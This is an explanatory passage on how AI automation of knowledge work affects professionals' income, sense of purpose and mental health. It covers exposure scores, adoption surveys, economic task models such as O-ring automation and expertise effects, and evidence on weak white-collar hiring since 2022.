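# Knowledge-work automation and the loss of professional purpose: effects on income, meaning and mental health

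## Knowledge work, automation and what a professional can lose

Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, analysis, judgement or design. Those who do it include lawyers, accountants, programmers, researchers, and many managers and civil servants. Computers have assisted this work for decades, but until the early 2020s people still did the parts that required years of training. AI systems can now do many of those parts, and many professionals fear that their employer will eventually prefer AI to them. They could lose their salary, as well as the sense that their work is worth doing and that they are good at it. Some lose their peace of mind well before their job is affected.

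Such fears are old, though for most of their history they were mainly about manual work and, later, routine clerical work. Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, traces them from the cotton gin and the Luddite riots onward and finds that worries about monotony, identity and the meaning of life are about as old as worries about the number of jobs. In 1966 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, already thought machines might take over the jobs of physicians, company presidents and professors.

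### Jobs, tasks and exposure

In an ordinary week, a junior lawyer in a commercial firm might read a few hundred pages of contracts to find clauses that could disrupt the sale of a company, look up case law, draft an agreement, write a note of a meeting, sit in on a client's call and negotiate minor points with a lawyer at another firm. Each of these is a task, or unit of work, and the six together make up her job.

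Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. One widely used version, by Eloundou and colleagues, counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity in it. If that holds for the reading, the research, the drafting and the note, the lawyer's exposure is four tasks out of six, or 67%. This score does not measure her chance of keeping her job, and it is not a good guide to whether she uses AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked US workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they do, and which they do with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use across occupations, depending on the score. The economists' explanation is that people take up AI for a task only when the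 gain outweighs the drawbacks of using it, some of which have little to do with what the software can do. For example, a law firm with many exposed tasks may use AI very little because it forbids staff to put client documents into a chatbot.

Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that AI helps a person do it. If software reads the contracts and sends a list of risky clauses straight to the partner in charge, the firm has automated the reading. If a junior lawyer runs the software and then studies the clauses on its list, the software has augmented her work. But most augmentation includes some automation when the task is divided into small enough steps. Here, the software does the first read and the lawyer checks the results.

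Displacement is the loss of an existing job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work. Automating a task does not necessarily displace anyone. The firm could use the lawyer's free hours for other matters, cut its prices and take on more clients, or decide that six juniors can now do the work of eight and dismiss two. Only the dismissals count as displacement, and they seem to be uncommon so far. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of the firms that use AI use it to augment tasks, while 2% report that it reduced employment.

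### Income, purpose and health

For a junior lawyer, income means both this year's salary and the much larger one she expects in ten years, since the early years of a legal career are partly an investment. Professional purpose is the meaning a person draws from practising a skilled occupation and from the difference their work makes. Health here mostly means mental health, including anxiety, depression and sleep. The three often decline together, and a long spell without pay can easily damage all of them. But they can also change separately, as they do for these four imaginary lawyers.

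The first is Anna, whose firm dismisses her after bringing in software for contract review. She had disliked the work for years. With six months' severance pay she starts training as a teacher, and she sleeps better than she has since university. Anna is a plain case of displacement, and she has lost income, but she had little purpose in the job to lose and her health has improved. (The relief could of course run out with the severance pay.)

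Ben still has his job and has had a raise. He used to draft agreements, and now he approves drafts written by software. When a deal goes well, he can no longer point to a good clause that he wrote. He would look successful in payroll data, but he has lost a sense of purpose. We can't tell from his salary whether his health has suffered too.

Nothing has changed in Carla's job. She writes her own drafts, her clients like her, and her firm has no plans to cut staff. But every week she reads that lawyers' jobs will be automated next, and she lies awake worrying about her mortgage. If the forecasts are wrong, she will have kept everything she was afraid of losing, but that won't make the years she spent worrying any less bad.

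David has a law degree but no job, because the firms that would once have hired him have halved their graduate intake. He is not displaced by the definition above, since he never had a job to lose. Layoff counts miss him too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that Goldman Sachs's tally of job cuts that companies blame on AI leaves out hiring freezes and posts that employers never advertise. Yet David has no income from the profession and no chance to practise it, and he may carry student debt that Anna paid off long ago.

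A steady employment figure is good news about people like Anna but weak evidence about Ben or Carla. It can also hide cases like David's, if older lawyers stay on while graduates wait to be hired. Similarly, a survey in which many professionals say they are frightened is evidence about Carla, but it does not show that anyone has lost a job.

### How far AI has come, and how much people use it

The Remote Labor Index is probably the measure of AI ability closest to paid professional work. It consists of real projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. An AI agent, meaning a system that works through many steps by itself, attempts each project, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026,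 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's previous version had managed 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, so more than half of the year's rise came from a single release. A freelance project is still closer to a task than to a job, because somebody has already worked out what the client needs before it starts, and junior lawyers, for example, spend a fair amount of their time working that out.

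AI use has grown far more slowly than AI's abilities. The Census Bureau asks US businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use it. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) gives the newest results, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives those from a year earlier. The best source on hours is Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly survey, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports its results.

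| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI in any function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) | Kent Applied |
| Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% (third quarter 2025) | 53% (third quarter 2026) | Kemp; Kemp |
| Employees using AI at work daily | 10% (third quarter 2025) | 16% (third quarter 2026) | Kemp; Kemp |
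| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter 2026) | FRED Blog |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter 2026) | FRED Blog |

The business figure depends on how the Bureau words its question and how it weights firms. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that among firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026. That rise is mostly due to the change in wording. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The figure also counts every firm equally, regardless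 of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but the share was 32% after weighting firms by how many people they employ.

Surveys of workers show even higher rates of AI use. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the two kinds of survey for late 2025 and finds that about 18% of firms and about 41% of workers used AI. The rates differ partly because people use AI without waiting for their employer to adopt it. If a junior lawyer checks a point of law with a chatbot on her own phone, she counts as an AI user, but her firm may truthfully answer that it doesn't use AI.

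Hours of use matter most in judging what AI has done to working lives so far, and they are few. In a 40-hour week, 6.3% is about two and a half hours of assisted work and 2.2% is a saving of about 53 minutes, averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, cite a slightly lower estimate by the same economists for early 2026, of 5.2% of work hours in the US and 1.5% to 2.8% in the European countries surveyed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two thirds use AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

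The time saved by AI is concentrated among a small group of heavy users. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly, while the 9% who say it saves them eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved. Savings rise steeply with education and income. In professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that includes law and accounting firms, 69.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 52.4% a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Even so, Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70% of the people who do it use AI.

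This gap between ability and use affects how to interpret nearly every study of the subject. Studies of employment or well-being with data up to 2024 or 2025 measured the effects of weaker systems that most people hardly used. A finding of no harm is informative about those years but only mildly reassuring about the next few. A jump on the Remote Labor Index is also not evidence that anyone has been harmed yet.

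### Reading the studies

Many of the better studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20% of junior lawyers reported serious distress in 2022 and 27% in 2026. Over the same years the share among physiotherapists, whose work AI has hardly touched, went from 15% to 19%. Blaming AI for the lawyers' whole rise of seven points would be a mistake, because something other than AI evidently made physiotherapists more distressed as well. Comparing the two groups in 2026 gives a gap of eight points, but five of those were there in 2022. The method subtracts one change from the other:

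(27 − 20) − (19 − 15) = 3 percentage points.

The estimate of three points is right only if, without AI, distress among lawyers would have risen by the same four points as among physiotherapists. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually check whether distress in the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years. That helps, but it would not detect the effect of a slump in company takeovers that hit only lawyers in 2023. The estimate can also be too small. If AI distresses physiotherapists too, the comparison subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure. And where researchers pick the affected group by its exposure score, they count many people who never use AI as affected, which also tends to pull the estimate towards zero.

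Scales of distress or meaning have no natural unit, so studies often give effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If lawyers' scores on a distress scale follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is one point. Nobody would notice that in a colleague. The average affected lawyer would score higher than 54% of unaffected ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect of 0.5 is five points, which friends might well notice, and would put the average affected lawyer above 69% of unaffected ones. Nikolova and colleagues found a small effect when they asked people to judge slogans for a health campaign and told some of them that an AI system had written the slogans. This lowered the meaning people found in the task by 0.07 standard deviations.

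Small effects can still matter when they reach many people. Suppose people whose distress scores are in the top tenth need treatment. If everyone's score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, about 12% will be above the original cutoff, or almost 19,000 more people among a million professionals. If scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations, about 22% will be above it.

A last difficulty is that surveys can easily link fear of replacement to distress without showing which causes the other. The fear may be making people like Carla ill. But depression makes most prospects look worse, so her distress may have come first and made her more pessimistic about the legal profession. Or her firm may be losing clients, which would give her good reason both to expect cuts and to sleep badly. Someone who fills in the questionnaire on a bad morning will also give gloomier answers to both questions.

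Following the same people over time removes some of the doubt. If, among lawyers who were equally distressed in spring, the more fearful ones are worse off by autumn, it is harder to argue that distress came first, though the failing firm could still explain the result. An experiment can go further by randomly assigning people to read either a forecast that AI will replace lawyers or an article about something else. Any difference in mood afterwards must then come from the forecast or from chance. However, such an experiment measures the effect of reading one article on one afternoon, not the effect of reading them for years, as Carla has.

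## Why AI can do a task without removing the job

A firm that automates some of its junior lawyers' tasks may still keep all the lawyers. Economists have worked out fairly precisely what determines whether it cuts jobs.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks. Machines can do some of them and the rest need people, and automation moves tasks from the people's part of the list to the machines' part. In the simple version that appears in lecture slides by Autor (2024), *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise*, every task counts equally and the numbers of workers and machines are fixed. Workers then earn a share of national income equal to the share of tasks they do, so that

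average wage = people's share of tasks × output per worker.

Suppose people do 60% of all tasks and machines take over one more percentage point. People's share falls to 59%, which by itself lowers the average wage by about 1.7%. This fall is called the displacement effect. But firms switch to machines because machines are cheaper, and the saving raises output per worker, which is called the productivity effect. If the machines do the newly automated tasks at half the cost of a person, output per worker rises by about 0.7%, and the average wage still falls by 1%. If they do them at a tenth of the cost, output per worker rises by 2.3% and the average wage rises by 0.6%. The average wage stays the same if the machines cost a little under a fifth as much as a person.

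The worst case for workers is a machine that is only just cheaper than they are. At 90% of the human cost, output per worker rises by a mere 0.1% and the wage falls by 1.6%. Economists call this "so-so" automation: people lose the task, and the economy gains almost nothing that could make up for it. A telephone company that replaces its support staff with a barely cheaper chatbot would be an example. So, for any given task, workers are better off losing it to an excellent AI system than to a mediocre one. (An excellent system will of course take over more tasks.)

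Automation reduces the share of tasks that people do, but that share grows again when an economy creates work that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Autor's historical examples of such new jobs include engineers, machinists, repairmen and managers in nineteenth-century Britain. Workers' share of income holds steady only if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, which is not guaranteed. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened over the three decades before their paper. They attribute the slowdown in employment growth to these two changes and slower productivity growth.

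Everyone in this simple model has a job, so all the harm from automation appears as lower pay. The model also has only one average wage, which could rise while a particular profession shrinks. Looking at one occupation at a time helps show when people lose their jobs.

### A hundred analysts

Suppose 100 analysts each write one market report a week, and AI halves the labour needed for half of their work, such as collecting data and making charts. Each report now takes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 times as much labour as before. If clients still buy 100 reports a week, 75 analysts can write them all.

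But clients may buy more. If labour is the only cost and prices follow costs, a report becomes 25% cheaper. The effect on sales depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, weekly sales become 100 × 0.75^(−e). Each report takes 0.75 of an analyst's week, so the number of analysts becomes

100 × 0.75^(1−e).

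| Elasticity of demand (e) | Reports sold per week | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 115 | 87 |
| 1 | 133 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 154 | 115 |

The AI does exactly the same work in every row. Whether analysts lose jobs or gain them depends entirely on their clients.

Elasticity matters even more when AI does most of the job. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from this remark and examines when it would be true. In the analysts' case, a report would take a tenth of the old labour, so the firm would have to sell ten times as many reports to keep all 100 people busy. It would sell that many if e = 1, but if e = 0.5 it would need only 32 of the 100 people.

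The formula rests on strong assumptions, and relaxing them often lowers the number of jobs it predicts. A firm with little competition may keep its price the same and take the saving as profit. Sales then stay flat and 75 analysts remain, whatever the value of e. If the firm passes on half of the saving, even an elasticity of 1.5 leaves only 92 analysts. Labour is also rarely the only cost. If it makes up 60% of the cost of a report, and data, offices and software make up the rest, the price falls by 15% instead of 25%. Keeping all 100 analysts in work would then require an elasticity of almost 1.8.

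Elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant. The first price cut may bring in small businesses that could never afford a market report, but eventually everyone who wants one has one. If e is 1.5 for the first improvement in AI and 0.5 for a second of the same size, employment goes from 100 to 115 and back to 100. But AI may also make the reports better, and then clients will buy more of them than they would if only the price had fallen.

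Growth at firms that use AI is weak evidence about the prospects of the people who work in the field. A firm that adopts AI before its rivals can undercut them and take their clients, so its own sales are very sensitive to price. It may hire analysts while the profession as a whole loses them.

### What exposure scores measure

Most forecasts of which jobs are at risk start from exposure scores, which contain no information about demand. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the most influential set, using 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, sorted the tasks into three groups. A task was directly exposed if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, indirectly exposed if that would require extra software built on the language model, and not exposed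 otherwise.

Their main score counts a directly exposed task as 1 and an indirectly exposed task as 0.5. If a chatbot alone could speed up the junior lawyer's meeting notes, but her reading, research and drafting needed special software, her exposure would fall from 67% to 42% (2.5 out of 6).

The headline result depends heavily on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues found that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. By the human ratings, that 19% falls to 3% if only tasks the chatbot could speed up by itself are counted, and rises to 49% if tasks that would need extra software are counted in full. They acknowledged that their raters knew AI well but mostly did not know the occupations, and that barbers came out as fairly exposed because the scores ignored how important a task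 is to its occupation. They did not forecast how fast firms would adopt AI, or try to separate tasks in which AI would help people from tasks in which it would replace them.

These ratings also describe the AI of early 2023. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores quickly become less valid as AI improves, and that no true set of exposure scores exists to check them against.

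More recent measures use records of what people do with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic published one called observed exposure. It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. A task gets full weight if people hand all of it to Claude and half weight if they work on it with Claude. Tasks that fill more of the working week count for more. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

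The older scores are a moderately good guide to the newer one. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between them across 756 occupations, so the theoretical score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the observed one. This correlation is partly circular, because Anthropic used the theoretical ratings to decide which tasks could count towards the observed score. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same objection to a similar hybrid score and concludes that it is not independent evidence of how widely workers have adopted AI. Claude's users are also not a random sample of the workforce.

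Even with better data on use, exposure would not predict job losses. A programmer who hands most of her coding to Claude has high observed exposure whether her employer is about to dismiss her or double her team. As a precedent, Anthropic cites a well-known attempt to measure which US jobs could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had seen healthy growth.

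### Bottlenecks and redrawn jobs

Exposure scores add up tasks as if each had a separate value, but in many jobs the value of each task depends on how well the others are done. A market report with excellent charts and a wrong conclusion is worth very little. Michael Kremer modeled this kind of production in 1993 by multiplying the quality of all the tasks together to get the value of the result. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

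Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to AI. Consider an analyst who spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, and set the quality of each at 1, so that output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over two of the tasks and does them at quality q. The analyst has 20 hours for each of the other two, and if quality rises in proportion to time, each reaches 2. Output is now

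q × q × 2 × 2 = 4q².

This is more than 1 whenever q is above 0.5, so the reports improve even if the AI does its tasks only slightly more than half as well as the analyst did, because she can concentrate on the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It makes the remaining human tasks, the bottlenecks, more valuable, and it can raise her pay. A simple exposure score would rate half of her job as exposed without accounting for these effects.

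The assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality is optimistic. If doubling the hours makes a task only 20% better, output is 1.44q², and the AI has to be at least 83% as good as she was to match her earlier output. Higher productivity also helps analysts in general only if clients want more or better reports.

Whether automating a task removes the job also depends on how many tasks the job has. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas and a co-author, gives the example of a firm that can automate one task for $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that need a person, the firm must still pay the salary after buying the software. If this is the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks. For this reason, Imas and his co-author worry more about lorry drivers, whose work is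 mostly driving, than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are far higher.

A reader of the essay argued that the same reasoning is bad news for consultants, because a firm will have little reason to replace them until only one or two of their tasks are left to automate, and then a strong reason to do so at once. Such workers would become "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". If that is right, years of rising pay are poor evidence that a job is safe.

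Being better than AI at a task may also protect people less than it seems to. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps and show that a firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI already does the steps around it. An analyst may be better than the software at spotting errors in a dataset. But if the software collects the data beforehand and draws the charts afterwards, pausing it for her to check may cost the firm more than the errors would. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is indeed more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones.

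Once AI takes over some tasks, employers can also reorganize the job around the rest. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors, in a hospital where technical staff handle quality control. If AI reads the images, the hospital could create a broader job that combines advice with supervision of the AI, or it could keep one senior doctor for advice and hire a specialist to monitor the software. The radiologist's skill at reading images, which used to justify the salary, may matter little either way. A study that follows the job title "radiologist" over time could easily miss the change. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) models how automation can reduce the value of work before it eliminates jobs.

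### Expert tasks and simple tasks

AI's effect on pay depends partly on whether it takes over the hard or the easy parts of a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that computers changed a great deal. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, so they would have had similar exposure scores. Computers took over that routine work, which for accounting clerks was mostly the simple part of the job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them to solve problems and make decisions. For inventory clerks, the routine work was the skilled part, such as computing prices, and the remaining work was mostly counting, stocking and weighing.

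| Occupation (United States) | Tasks that computers took over | Employment, 1980 to 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mostly simple | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | Mostly expert | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that a worker must be able to do every task in the job that no machine does. If computers take over the simple tasks, everyone in the job has to be good at the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. If computers take over the hard tasks, people without the old training can do the job, and the extra competition pushes pay down. Employment grows, but clerks who spent years learning the skill are worse off.

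To find out whether this holds more widely, they compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 and identified which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They measured a task's expertise by the vocabulary in its description, on the assumption that specialised tasks are described with rare words that belong to one field. Across 303 occupations, pay fell and employment rose relative to the average in those that lost expert tasks, while the reverse happened in those that lost simple tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

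The pattern in the data is clearer than the reason for it. Autor and Thompson's model assumes an elasticity of demand above one, so demand always grows proportionally more than costs fall. They acknowledge that accounting clerks may instead have become fewer because firms needed only so much accounting, as in the analysts' case with e = 0.5. Their evidence also comes from decades when computers mainly did routine work, whereas language models can draft contracts and search case law, which are among a junior lawyer's most expert tasks. If the theory also applies to language models, law could become easier to enter and worse paid, although licensing rules would keep many newcomers out.

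### Will AI always leave tasks for people?

People often answer the fear of replacement by saying that there will always be something AI can't do. This can reassure a professional only if some tasks stay human, she can do them and earn a good living from them, customers want enough of them, and AI does not reach them before she has had time to adapt.

Economists disagree about whether humans will keep doing essential tasks. Gans thinks judgement can remain a bottleneck in medicine, management and professional services. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the economics blog Marginal Revolution took Gans and Goldfarb's result as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian add that some work is valuable because a human does it. People would not watch machines play football for the same reasons they watch humans play.

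Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite conclusion about essential work. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. If only people do some of the work that economic growth depends on, that work becomes relatively scarce as AI produces more of everything else. Its price then rises until it is worth automating, however much computing that takes. People may keep work that growth does not depend on, which he suggests might include crafts, hospitality, design and the work of judges. But nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

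The two sides contradict each other less than they appear to. Gans and Goldfarb show that labour income can rise while automation is partial, and Restrepo describes the end state if his assumptions hold. Even in his model, total wages end up higher than before AI, because workers could otherwise have kept producing as they did before. Thompson and colleagues find this much less certain, because the economy is already partly automated and pay has tended to fall when machines take over workers' most expert tasks. The two sides disagree mainly about how long automation will stay partial, and whether there is any essential work that AI could not do however much was spent on it.

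Even if some tasks stay human, they may not support the people who now depend on them. If a lawyer's only remaining task is to reassure clients, many people without law degrees can do that too. Customers would also have to want far more of the remaining tasks for them to support the same people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) derives that labour income collapses in an economy close to full automation if the share of tasks that need people shrinks faster than the value of those tasks grows. If that share halved every year, the remaining work would have to at least double in value every year to keep total labour income from falling.

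Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects AI to change work over years and probably decades, mostly within existing roles and without persistent mass unemployment, though some occupations may change quickly. Cost is one reason for delay. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people will make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Cost may protect knowledge work less, since one general-purpose model can serve many firms without new machinery. AI's abilities can also grow quickly, as its rise on the Remote Labor Index since late 2025 shows.

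In Restrepo's model, how automation might affect a profession depends on what limits it. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks as their pay adjusts. If nobody yet knows how to make AI do the work, firms adopt it as soon as somebody finds out, and pay can drop suddenly. This drop is certain when the last task is automated, because until then workers earn extra for being the only ones who can do it.

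## White-collar employment as a whole

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 accountants, 120 retire or quit in a usual year, employers lay off 20, and firms hire 160, so the profession grows to 1,020. If firms hire only 130 instead, hiring is down by 19% and total employment falls by 1%, to 990. That is 30 jobs below the past trend, even though layoffs have not changed.

Since 2022, US white-collar employment has slipped and is now well below its earlier trend. Hiring has slowed, but employers are not laying off unusually many people. AI is probably one reason for the weak hiring, though it is much harder to say how much of the weakness it explains. Most attempts to isolate AI's effect on professionals of all ages have found little or no effect.

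### The missing jobs

The largest figure comes from a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, which is 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. RAISE US has some stake in the subject. It started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

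A gap of this kind is weak evidence about causes. It is the difference between an actual figure and an assumed trend, so its size depends on the trend chosen. If the trend had grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly over the nearly seven years since the end of 2019, the gap would be about 800,000. If it had grown 0.7 points more slowly, there would be no gap. Slower growth in the working-age population could account for some of that difference without any effect from AI.

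The gap also reflects everything that has happened to office work since 2019. The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain it, and point to higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic. The hiring boom helps explain the fall since April 2023, because many firms then had more staff than they needed. It explains the gap less well, since a firm that only undoes its overhiring returns to its old trend and doesn't fall below it. High interest rates can push employment below the trend, because expensive borrowing leads to fewer company takeovers, fewer property deals and less money for start-ups, and so less work for lawyers, bankers and programmers.

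The timing makes it unlikely that AI started the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) covers a slightly different group of jobs, those in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, calls these sectors the white-collar core of the economy. They added an average of 569,000 jobs a year in the 2010s. Their employment peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was too early for firms to have replaced staff with it. By early 2026, employment had fallen 1.9%. AI could still have prolonged a decline that something else began. These sectors have kept increasing their output with fewer people, which could mean that AI is replacing staff, but also that firms had been overstaffed. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers*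 (2026) describes AI as one part of a wider push to automate, alongside the correction of overhiring and efforts to streamline operations.

### Slower hiring

Weak hiring can raise unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. Suppose that each month 1% of workers become unemployed and 30% of the unemployed find a job. Unemployment then settles at 1/(1 + 30), or 3.2%. If only 20% find a job each month, it settles at 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%, and the average search lengthens from a little over three months to five.

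*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, finds that US unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster than before, but those who become unemployed take longer to find new work.

Experienced workers are also affected. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, a Richmond Fed paper by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), separates people with stable careers, who are almost always employed and make up about 55% of the population, from a smaller group who want steady work but lose jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the chance of finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for unemployed people in the first group and by only 2 points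 for those in the second. In the Great Recession, the falls were 19 and 10 points. The recent decline for people entering the labour force was modest by comparison. A 45-year-old accountant may therefore be no more likely to lose her job than in 2022, but if she did, she would probably take longer to find another.

In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso estimate how much AI could have contributed to the fall in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. They split workers by exposure to AI and calculate each group's contribution, which depends on how far its own rate fell and on its share of the unemployed. The rate fell most among people with stable careers in highly exposed occupations, but few of the unemployed are in this group, so it accounts for at most about a third of the overall fall. Workers in less exposed occupations account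 for roughly half. They conclude that AI is an important factor but not the dominant one.

Even a third may be an overestimate. The economists' exposure score comes from a working paper that predates ChatGPT and compares job tasks with the text of AI patents. Computer programmers, financial analysts and engineers score highly, but they also work in fields that are sensitive to interest rates or that hired heavily during the pandemic. The only similar gap in the earlier data opened in the early 2000s. The economists attribute it to the spread of personal computers, but many programmers also lost their jobs in the years after the dot-com crash for reasons that had little to do with automation.

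The Dallas Fed finds that employment has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but only among younger workers, and that the effect on total unemployment has been slight. Its economists trace the fall mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, and less to layoffs or slow job-finding among the unemployed. This need not contradict Kaymak's result, because the two analyses measure different things. A student who has a job waiting when she graduates never counts as unemployed, so if employers make fewer such offers, youth employment can fall by more than any study of the unemployed would show.

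### Comparing occupations and firms

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, looks for the effect of AI in the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. Their first analysis, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, found a broadly stable labour market. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and no clear link between changes in the occupational mix and the arrival of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

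This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily go undetected. If an occupation employs 1% of all workers and loses 2% of its jobs, its share drops to 0.98%, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary fluctuation. The occupational mix also stays the same if firms hire fewer junior accountants and keep more senior ones.

Another weakness of comparing occupations is that exposure scores do not show who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly whether they used it. They invited 115,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, journalists and software developers, to a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation before and after ChatGPT appeared.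 Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare people who had taken up chatbots with similar people who had not.

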